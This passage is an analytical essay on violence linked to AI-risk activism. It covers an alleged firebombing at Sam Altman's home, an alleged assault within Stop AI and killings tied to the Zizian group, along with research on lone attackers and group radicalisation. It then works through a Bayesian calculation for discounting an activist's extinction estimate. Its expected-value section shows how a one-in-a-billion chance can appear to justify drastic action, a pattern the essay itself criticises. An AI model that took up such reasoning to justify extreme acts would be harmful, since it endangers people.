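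He had very little to do with either protest group. PauseAI says he joined its public server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He held no role and attended no events. In December 2025 he wrote on the server that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". At Stop AI, according to a statement that Goldman quotes, he introduced himself, asked his question about violence, received "a firm 'yes'" and stopped posting.

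Lawyers for the young man accused of attacking Sam Altman say he was in a mental health crisis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had autism and a history of mental illness, and called the case "a property crime at best". His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had never been arrested before. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder, citing documents he allegedly wrote, one of which called for killing AI executives.

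The suspect faces eight state charges, two of them for attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Federal prosecutors have also brought firearms and explosives charges. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). On 8 July his lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of trying the case, but that the defense was not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

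The lawyers' dispute resembles a distinction that McCauley and Moskalenko drew in a 2014 paper on people who attack alone. Some are mentally ill and isolated, with a grievance and some experience of weapons. Others are neither ill nor isolated, but they feel the suffering of strangers so strongly that they think they have to act. Ward's account would put Moreno-Gama in the first category, and Jenkins's is closer to the second. The interviewer thought he seemed "earnest" and "cogent" in January, but that is weak evidence of his state of mind in April.

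He may not have been alone, either. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They were considering whether she had helped him, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

On what is known so far, della Porta's account fits this case badly, because he didn't belong to a close-knit group that could have hardened him. PauseAI's account fits better, since he looks like the isolated and desperate individual its statement describes. But he had been in contact with PauseAI for two years, and this did not restrain him. 34 messages are hardly contact, though, and an organisation can't restrain people just by having a server they can join.

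The ban on violent talk kept the subject off Stop AI's forum, but it also ended the only conversation the group was having with someone who wanted to discuss it. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist acts alone or nearly so. In about 64% of the cases, the offender had told family or friends what he intended. When people ask whether they may talk about violence, it is sometimes worth replying privately to ask why they want to know. Volunteer moderators have no training for this, and most people who ask a strange question online are harmless, so it would be unfair to blame Stop AI for giving a short answer.

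### The Zizians

Isolation is most obvious in the third case. Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz, was once on the edge of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who met through Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly. A small circle formed around LaSota. The Associated Press's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes its members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence.

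In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others for blocking the exits of a retreat centre in California where a rationalist organisation was holding an event. Most of the rationalist community broke with them. Members of the circle lived on an old tugboat, then in vans and trailers on a man's land in Vallejo. They fell out with him over rent.

The deaths began in 2022. Prosecutors say members attacked the landlord that year, and one of the group died in the incident. A few weeks later, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were killed in Pennsylvania. The Associated Press reports that she has been called a person of interest. The landlord was killed in January 2025, and prosecutors have charged a member of the group. Three days later, border agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt. Youngblut allegedly opened fire, and Bauckholt and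 one of the agents died. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to CBS News.

The following month, a landowner in Maryland found LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank living in box trucks. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reports that by February 2026 seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial. Fortune (2026) reported soon afterwards that Blank had made bail.

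The six people who died were two members of the group, a member's parents, a landlord and a border agent. None of them was an AI developer, so the case is poor evidence that fear of AI leads people to attack AI companies. It better illustrates what can happen to a small group that has fallen out with everyone else.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, examined several of its insular groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, 2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. In the damaging ones, members tended to rely on each other for work, housing and friendship, spend long hours analysing each other's minds, and believe that the future of the world depended on what they did. The belief that AI might soon end the world made it easier to treat a quarrel between housemates as enormously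 important. But many rationalists hold that belief, keep ordinary jobs and friends, and have not joined anything like the Zizians.

Most of this fits the patterns that McCauley, Moskalenko and della Porta describe. The group had lost its outside ties, lived in close quarters, and faced lawsuits and police. LaSota's blog also promoted the idea that a person should never give in to coercion, because people who always fight back are safer from threats. Anyone who took that seriously would find it hard to back down from a landlord or a border agent.

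The three people arrested in Maryland seem to have remained close in jail. CBS News reports that they asked to prepare their defense together at a hearing in January 2026. LaSota told the judge, "I repudiate any notion of protecting me from our codefendants", and the other two agreed. This is only a hint of unusual loyalty, since defendants often have good legal reasons to cooperate.

It isn't clear how much difference the isolation made. People willing to live in a truck for their beliefs were unusual before they moved in, and things might have ended badly for some of them whoever they spent time with. Reporters have described the group's ideas in detail, but there is no similar group with the same ideas and more outside friends to compare it with.

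### What differed

| | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama | The Zizians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties within a group | Strong: he co-founded Stop AI | Very weak: 34 messages on one server, a brief exchange on another | Very strong: members lived together |
| Ties outside it | His colleagues dealt regularly with lawyers, reporters and police | Parents, a job at a pizzeria, college | Few by 2025 |
| Rule against violence | Yes | Yes, on both servers | None publicly known |
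| Power to expel | Members used it | Moderators could ban him | No known procedure |
| Outcome | Alleged assault on a colleague, then disappearance | Alleged firebombing, nobody hurt | Six deaths that police link to the group |

Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had both encountered a rule against violence, so that does not distinguish them. But Kirchner had colleagues who knew him well enough to notice a change within hours and take it seriously, and Moreno-Gama apparently did not. The same closeness that gave Stop AI's members this warning also makes polarization likely, and it may have made their views about AI less accurate.

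Close groups look much more dangerous when they have no ties to outsiders. The Zizians knew each other at least as well as Stop AI's members did, but by the end nobody in their circle seems to have been willing to call the police about a friend. Hall and Kaufmyn could do so because Kirchner had broken one of Stop AI's rules, and because they cared what people outside the group would think of them.

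A protester who suspects that her friends have inflated her estimate of AI risk would probably do better to keep them and add friends who disagree with her and would notice if she stopped turning up. She could also find out what her group would do if a member started talking about violence. If nobody knows, or if they would keep it among themselves, that is a better reason to leave than any member's estimate of the risk.

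Expulsion is an unreliable safeguard because it can leave dangerous people with fewer friends to restrain them. PauseAI expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter, who then founded a group with looser rules. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and within days nobody knew where he was. The rationalist community cut off LaSota's circle, which became more isolated as a result. Each time, the people who remained were safer, but those who left had less to hold them back. Stop AI couldn't be expected to keep Kirchner after he punched its leader in the head, and it was right to tell the police and the companies when it expelled him, since he could still have been a danger to people outside the group.

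Most people who take part in blockades go no further. Reichstadter was chaining himself to fences in 2022 and was still sitting in a doorway in November 2026, and Kaufmyn went to jail without hurting anyone. Kirchner and LaSota had both taken part in blockades before the alleged violence, which fits the slippery slope McCauley and Moskalenko describe, where each small step makes the next one easier. But people who knew only about those two would greatly overestimate how often blockaders turn to violence.

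### Fear without a group

Both accounts of what groups do leave out people who absorb the message but never join. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Moreno-Gama's story gives this some support. He found Yudkowsky's arguments on his own by watching videos, which did not connect him with friends who would notice how he was reacting.

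PauseAI's argument is a comparison between frightened people who join a peaceful organisation and frightened people who don't, and those who join are probably less dangerous. The strongest reason to doubt the argument is that PauseAI also tries to frighten more people. If a campaign alarms a million people and gives a thousand of them something useful to do, the other 999,000 are frightened without a group to restrain them. PauseAI could answer that people would hear about the danger anyway, from Hinton or from the AI companies themselves, and that it would be wrong to hide a real danger because a few people might react violently. Both answers are reasonable, but the second is an ethical argument and doesn't address whether the campaign adds to the risk.

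Jordyn Abrams makes a broader version of Weiss-Blatt's argument in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published in November by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Abrams thinks hostile content about technology on social media can lead people towards violence by two routes. Some come to want AI, or industrial society altogether, destroyed. Others already belong to an extremist movement, such as eco-fascism, that uses anger about technology to win recruits. Abrams also cites a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

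That finding deserves some weight, but it is about what people support, not what they do. McCauley and Moskalenko stress this difference because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them. An association also doesn't establish whether the fear of technology or the support for violence came first. People who already favour violence may be more afraid of many things, including technology. Fear of technology in general is also different from the belief that a future AI will cause extinction. Many of the extremists whom Abrams discusses see all technology as one "mega-machine" that must be dismantled, whereas Stop AI doesn't object to everyday technology such as dishwashers.

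Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath whose work Abrams draws on, warned Goldman against confusing these movements with each other. He would rather people engage with the critics of AI than dismiss them. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, began breaking machines after nobody listened to their complaints about losing their livelihoods. On that view, governments and AI companies can also make violence less likely by giving peaceful protesters some evidence that their methods work.

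### Why the cases don't give a rate

These cases are too few to give a precise probability that a member will turn violent. Stop AI had about 19 members and volunteers, and its members accuse one of them of violence, which is a rate of about 5%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 26%. The estimate also depends on which acts and which people are counted. If only attacks on AI developers count, the figure for Stop AI is zero out of 19, which would still be unsurprising if the true rate were 10%. Counting everyone who ever posted on a public server as a member would add Moreno-Gama to the offenders, but it would also add thousands of harmless people to the membership.

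The cases are also famous because they went badly. People rarely write about a group whose members talked a friend out of an attack, and the public knows about Stop AI's intervention only because Kirchner disappeared. Quiet groups are harder to find, and Brennan could count half a dozen strange rationalist groups partly because several had ended in scandal.

Even an accurate count of violent people inside and outside protest groups wouldn't show whether the groups push people further or hold them back. Suppose 100,000 people are terrified of AI, 2,000 of them join protest groups, and one person in the groups and one outside them become violent. The rate of violence is then 49 times as high in the groups. The groups may have radicalised their violent member. Or they may have attracted the 2,000 most desperate people, three of whom would have become violent on their own, and kept two of those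 three from doing so.

Randomly assigning people to groups would separate the effect of membership from self-selection, but violence is too rare for that to be practical. If one frightened person in 50,000 became violent each year, a researcher would have to follow 500,000 of them for a year to expect ten cases. If joining a group halved the risk, another 500,000 people in groups would produce about five. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if groups had no effect. PauseAI and Stop AI together have far fewer than 500,000 members.

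## How large the discount should be: a worked calculation

Nobody has measured how far a protester's confidence exceeds what her evidence supports, so the discount has to be calculated from assumptions. Doing this also shows which assumptions matter. The example here is an invented activist who puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe this century at 90%. She belongs to a direct-action group and shares a house with some of its members. Every figure about her is an assumption that readers can replace with their own.

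### Correcting an extreme estimate

Pupils who get the highest marks in an exam usually do slightly worse if they take a similar one the next week, because luck helped put them at the top. If luck accounts for half the variation in marks, the best guess about a pupil's real ability is halfway between her mark and the class average.

Estimates of AI risk call for the same treatment. People's estimates differ partly because some people understand the question better, and partly because of mistakes, moods and the accident of whom they talked to. Let *k* be the share of the variation that reflects real insight. Then, in log-odds,

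corrected = group mean + k × (own − group mean).

The *reference group* is the people whose average serves as the starting point. Suppose their average is 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds, and the activist is at 90%, or +2.2. The gap is 4.4, and *k* is the share of it she keeps. If *k* is 0.75, she ends at 75%. A *k* of 0.5 takes her to 50%, and a *k* of 0.25 takes her to 25%. A *k* of 1 means no discount, and a *k* of 0 means she adopts the group's view.

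Unusually calm people have to correct their estimates too. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% should raise it to about 1% if *k* is 0.5 and the reference group's estimate is 10%.

*k* is the share of the disagreement between people that comes from insight. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. This doesn't imply a *k* of 0.5, because the panel's figures can't be used to work out how much of that disagreement comes from insight.

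An upper limit on *k* is easier to find. If someone answers the same question differently a week later, and nothing has happened in between, the difference is noise. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question five times each. Lasting differences between models and their settings accounted for about 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest was change from one run to the next. If people were equally erratic, *k* for a single answer couldn't be above 0.54. It could be much lower, since someone can give the same wrong answer every week. The activist could write down her estimate on the first of each month without looking at the previous one, and see how much it moves.

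Her estimate of 90% is also higher than at least 95% of those given by the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk. The formula shrinks every gap by the same proportion, which gives outliers too much weight if huge mistakes are more common than huge insights. That seems likely, so she should probably use a lower *k* than someone whose estimate is 40%.

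### Selected for the same estimate

If the activist's estimate is what brought her into the group, she doesn't have to lower it further to account for the group attracting alarmed people. Suppose a school puts every pupil who scored above 90 into a special class. Most of them were probably a little lucky, but the correction has already allowed for that. A pupil's place in the class adds no information beyond her mark.

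Selection on temperament is different because it can provide new information. Suppose insight accounts for half of the variation in people's estimates, natural anxiety for a quarter and other errors for the remaining quarter. If someone's estimate is 4.4 above the average, the best guess is that 2.2 of that comes from insight, 1.1 from anxiety and 1.1 from other errors. The first correction therefore already includes the assumption that she is more anxious than most people.

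If she learns that anxiety did raise her estimate by 1.1, she stays at 50%. If it turns out to have raised her estimate by 2.2, she should go down to 32%. If she has good evidence that anxiety had no effect on her, she should go up to 68%. She needs a second correction only if joining the group reveals more about her temperament than her estimate did, and a willingness to go to jail mostly reveals courage or free time.

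### Ten friends who agree

After lowering her estimate to 50%, the activist might raise it again because ten comrades agree with her. Suppose that each comrade's agreement would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.25 if the comrade had reached the same view independently. Ten independent comrades would then raise her estimate from 50% back to 90%.

But the ten have read the same authors and talked to each other, so their errors are related. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Then *n* people count as

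n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voices. With ten comrades and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Their agreement takes her from 50% to only 60%. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because a hundred comrades would count as 1.98 voices and no number of them could count as more than two.

Her comrades' opinions count for even less if the group admitted them because they agreed. If only believers can join, all ten would agree whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement is no evidence and she stays at 50%. Suppose that half of the people who look into the question would come to believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% would if it were not. That would give a multiplier of 1.25. If sceptics can join but are only a quarter as likely as believers to join and stay, the multiplier for each member falls to 1.1, and the ten comrades take her to about 54%.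 If her original 90% already took her friends' opinions into account, she can't add even this increase.

*A potential problem with group epistemics* uses a small model to show how a group can count the same evidence repeatedly. Several people investigate a question in turn. Each finds one new piece of evidence and reads all the earlier conclusions, wrongly treating them as independent of each other. In a group of ten, the first person's evidence counts ten times, the second person's nine times and the last person's once.

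Suppose the first three pieces of evidence pointed towards yes and the other seven towards no. Someone who counted each piece once would arrive at 33%. The tenth person in the chain arrives at 49%, and is much too sure of that figure because she thinks she has 55 pieces when there are only ten. The founders of a protest group are usually alarmed already, so whatever alarmed them gets counted most often.

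### Undoing the shift since joining

Someone who wrote down an estimate before joining can use a different method, which needs neither a reference group nor a *k*. Suppose one of the activist's housemates joined at 40% and is now at 80%. He concludes that half of the shift, measured in log-odds, came from new evidence about AI and half from hearing the same fears every evening. His log-odds rose from −0.4 to +1.4. Keeping only the half he attributes to evidence puts them at +0.5, which is 62%. If the activist also joined at 40% and kept half of her rise, she would go from 90% to 71%.

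The difficult part is estimating how much of the shift the evidence justifies, and it could be a large share. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a year of huge advances in autonomy, cyber capability and AI's usefulness for AI research, which gave people who paid attention reason to change their minds.

Forecasters who followed the same news but didn't live with protesters offer a useful comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on people who forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4. The scale measures how much AI will change the world, not whether it will kill everyone, and the panel may have reacted too slowly. Still, if the activist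 went from 40% to 90% over the same months, the news probably explains less than half of the increase.

This method also leaves out everything that happened before the first meeting. At 40% she was already far more worried than the reference group, and the chance events that made her so worried may have had nothing to do with evidence.

### Counting the same error twice

A conscientious activist might apply every correction to be safe. Undoing the shift since she joined would take her from 90% to 71%, and moving halfway to the reference group would then take her to 34%. If she also subtracted 1.1 from her log-odds for an anxious temperament, she would finish at 15%, which removes nearly all of the difference between her estimate and the reference group's.

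Each of those steps is reasonable alone, but together they correct for the same error several times. She chose a *k* of 0.5 because she thought half of the difference between people came from error of all kinds, including errors her friends had talked her into. Once she has removed her friends' influence, less of the remaining gap is error, so *k* should be higher. If she undoes the shift and then uses a *k* of 0.75, she ends at 53%, close to the 50% she got from the first correction alone.

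She therefore has to choose between two methods. She can correct her confidence towards that of a reference group and then not let her comrades' agreement raise it again, or she can undo the shift in her confidence since she joined. The first method is more complete because it also covers errors from before she joined, but she has to find the right reference group first.

### Whose average to start from

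The starting point matters about as much as *k*. The activist's 90% becomes:

| Reference group | Its median | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters | 0.12% | 49% | 9% | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 71% | 41% | 16% |
| The assumption used so far | 10% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The questions were not identical. For example, the researchers' question had no time limit, and the safety leaders' question covered disasters of every kind. The medians are safer to use than the means, because a few very high answers raised the researchers' mean to 16%. Averaging the researchers' log-odds directly is impossible, because some of them answered 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity.

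AI researchers are the obvious choice, but critics have questioned the survey of them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many took the doomers' point of view. If many sceptics did the same, the true median among AI researchers would be below 5%.

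AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has a fairly convincing answer in its *FAQ* to the concern that alarmed volunteers produced the figure. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. But these researchers' answers also make the figure a less authoritative standard, because they had hardly considered the question.

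The researchers' answers are also three years old, and opinion has probably changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That suggests they are more worried, but it can't replace the 5% estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could easily want a slowdown.

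Even "AI researchers" covers groups with different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The activist's starting point would therefore depend on whether she took it from a university department or from the company she is blockading.

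Forecasters have the best records on ordinary events, but AI has tended to improve faster than they expected. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half hours. The evaluation group METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate the danger, though their view of the danger could still be right.

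The safety leaders know the arguments best, but they came through the same filters as the activist. A similar problem arises in philosophy over the existence of God. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* responds to a survey in which 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism. It argues that the relevant experts, if there are any, are the specialists in philosophy of religion, who are much more likely to believe in God. But believers are more likely to want a career in the subject, so the specialists' opinions may reflect who entered the field more than what they learned there.

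An activist who wants a high starting estimate can find one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both know a great deal about AI, but choosing them because their estimates are high would defeat the purpose of the correction.

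Choosing the audience at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard would do the same. Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70% during the evening. With a *k* of 0.5, the activist would correct her 90% to 75% if she compared herself with the audience at the start of the talk, and to 82% if she compared herself with the audience at the end.

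Language models may not be a neutral alternative. The median estimate from Kauk's 241 models was 10%, and nine in ten of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters and the like, so the estimates may largely reflect the surveys she has already looked at. Kauk also warns that the answers are not independent judgments. If the models' errors correlate at 0.5, all 241 estimates together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

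To choose a reference group, the activist also has to decide who judges AI risk well, and her answer depends on her own views about AI risk. Asking experts whom to include leads to a regress, because she would first have to choose those experts.

She can't avoid the regress completely, but she can reduce its effect by setting *k* separately for each group. She has read far more about extinction than the average AI researcher, so a larger share of the gap between them may be insight. She has no such advantage over the safety leaders. With a *k* of 0.5 for the researchers she ends at 41%, and with a *k* of 0.25 for the safety leaders she ends at 43%. She can also decide how to choose the group, for example by its record of predicting AI progress since 2023, before she looks up its estimate of the risk.

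The group's estimate has to cover the same period as the activist's. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, expected it in 2050. An activist who expects a catastrophe within three years would need the panel's estimate for those three years, which would presumably be far below 10%.

### What Elga and Christensen would make of k

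Philosophers rarely quantify higher-order evidence, but several of their disputes about it are in effect about how large *k* should be. In 2007 Adam Elga defended the *equal weight view*, which says that someone who disagrees with a person she had considered as good a judge as herself should think the two of them equally likely to be right. If one person's probability is 90% and the other's is 10%, splitting the difference in log-odds gives 50%, the same as a *k* of 0.5.

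Under this view, someone who is outnumbered has to move much further toward the critics' estimate. If the 10% is the average of ten independent people who each judge as well as the activist, hers is one opinion out of eleven, so her *k* is 1/11 and she ends at 14%. But critics can share errors too. If the ten critics' errors correlate at 0.5, they count as 1.8 independent opinions, just as her ten comrades did, and she ends at 35%.

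David Christensen considers two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually reliable, but one makes each share $43 and the other makes it $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Neither can use their own answer as proof that the other made a mistake, because the calculation behind it is in dispute. This is close to Vavova's rule. Applied to AI, it means the activist has to set *k* without using the arguments that AI could cause extinction. She can consider how often her past predictions came true and how carefully she has read her critics.

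Christensen allows an exception for absurd answers. If the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other person can remain confident of $43. Anyone can check that a share can't be larger than the bill, whatever they think of either person's arithmetic. Nobody has an equally simple check on the chance of extinction, even if an estimate of 0.12% feels just as absurd to an activist.

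Elga also allows a higher *k*. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related matters, so each may already have thought the other a poor judge before considering abortion itself. In that case, neither has to give the other's view equal weight. The activist and her critics likewise disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether companies are honest about it and whether models can have goals of their own.

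However, events have begun to settle some of these related questions. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. An activist who wrote in 2021 that this would happen by 2025 has some independent evidence that she judges AI progress better than those forecasters did, and can justify a higher *k*. If she only remembers expecting it, she should be more cautious about raising it.

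Roger White and Miriam Schoenfield, who think people may often keep a belief after learning how they came by it, would probably accept a higher *k* than Christensen. None of these philosophers offers a way to calculate *k*.

### What the discount does to the decision

Suppose the activist accepts the middle figure and goes from 90% to 50%. The expected benefit of a blockade is

p × q × V,

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if she does nothing, *q* is the chance that the blockade prevents a catastrophe that was otherwise coming, and *V* is the value of preventing it. Since the benefit is proportional to *p*, the discount cuts it by 44%.

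That is seldom enough to change the decision when the stakes are extinction. If *V* is eight billion lives and *q* is one in a billion, the blockade saves an average of 7.2 lives when *p* is 90%, 4 when it is 50%, and 0.8 when it is 10%. Any of these would seem to justify two weeks in jail and a blocked entrance. By this calculation, someone doesn't have to be nearly certain of anything to blockade OpenAI, and a critic who persuades her to lower *p* to 50% hasn't given her a reason to stay at home.

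The discount matters more for costs that she will bear only if there is no catastrophe. A criminal record or an abandoned career does its damage over decades, so it matters much less if everyone is about to die. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, she gives these costs a weight of 10%, and if she lowers it to 50%, their weight rises to 50%. That change nearly halves the expected benefit and makes the expected cost five times as large, so the ratio of benefit to cost falls by a factor of nine. This may not matter for one blockade, but it could for a student who is thinking of leaving university to protest full time.

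The discount hardly affects the choice between two ways of preventing the same catastrophe. If an hour holding a placard on the sidewalk does more to prevent extinction than an hour blocking the doorway, that is true whether the risk is 90% or 50%.

If a calculation comes out in favor of a blockade at almost any credence, she should also be suspicious of it, because it would come out in favor of almost anything else that had one chance in a billion of saving the world. The result depends entirely on *q*, which is invented, and nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from zero. *q* could also be negative. If blockades make the public less willing to listen to warnings about AI, they make catastrophe slightly more likely, and the expected harm grows with *p*. At a *p* of 90%, a *q* of minus one in a billion means 7.2 more deaths on average.

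### The belief that blockades work

Whether the blockade is worthwhile therefore depends first on whether *q* is positive. The activist's opinion about that is also subject to selection, because people who fear AI but think blockades are useless don't join them. The unilateralist's curse and the overconfident students in the sit-ins suggest that those who do act tend to be too hopeful.

The same formula works for this belief. Suppose people who share her fear put the chance that a blockade does more good than harm at 20% on average (averaging in log-odds), and she puts it at 80%. With a *k* of 0.5, she should come down to 50%, and with a *k* of 0.25, to 33%.

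Suppose also that a good blockade would help exactly as much as a bad one would hurt. If the blockade has an 80% chance of helping, its expected effect is 60% of that of a blockade sure to help. At 50% the expected effect is zero, and at 33% the blockade does more harm than good on average. A *k* of 0.5 removed 44% of the expected benefit when she applied it to her fear of extinction, but it removes all of the benefit when she applies it to her confidence that the blockade would help.

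*k* is probably lower for this belief as well, because she spent years reading about AI, not protest. She could have better evidence if she has organised protests or studied what earlier ones achieved. The 20% might be too low if her more cautious friends have never protested about anything.

She can also test this belief much sooner than her belief about extinction. Before the next blockade, she could write down how she expects it to change local support for a ban on AGI, then have someone poll one random sample of residents the week before and another the week after. Each sample would need about 1,600 people to reliably detect a change of five percentage points, which is expensive for a group of Stop AI's size. Funders of AI safety work could afford it, and they have as much reason as she does to want the answer.
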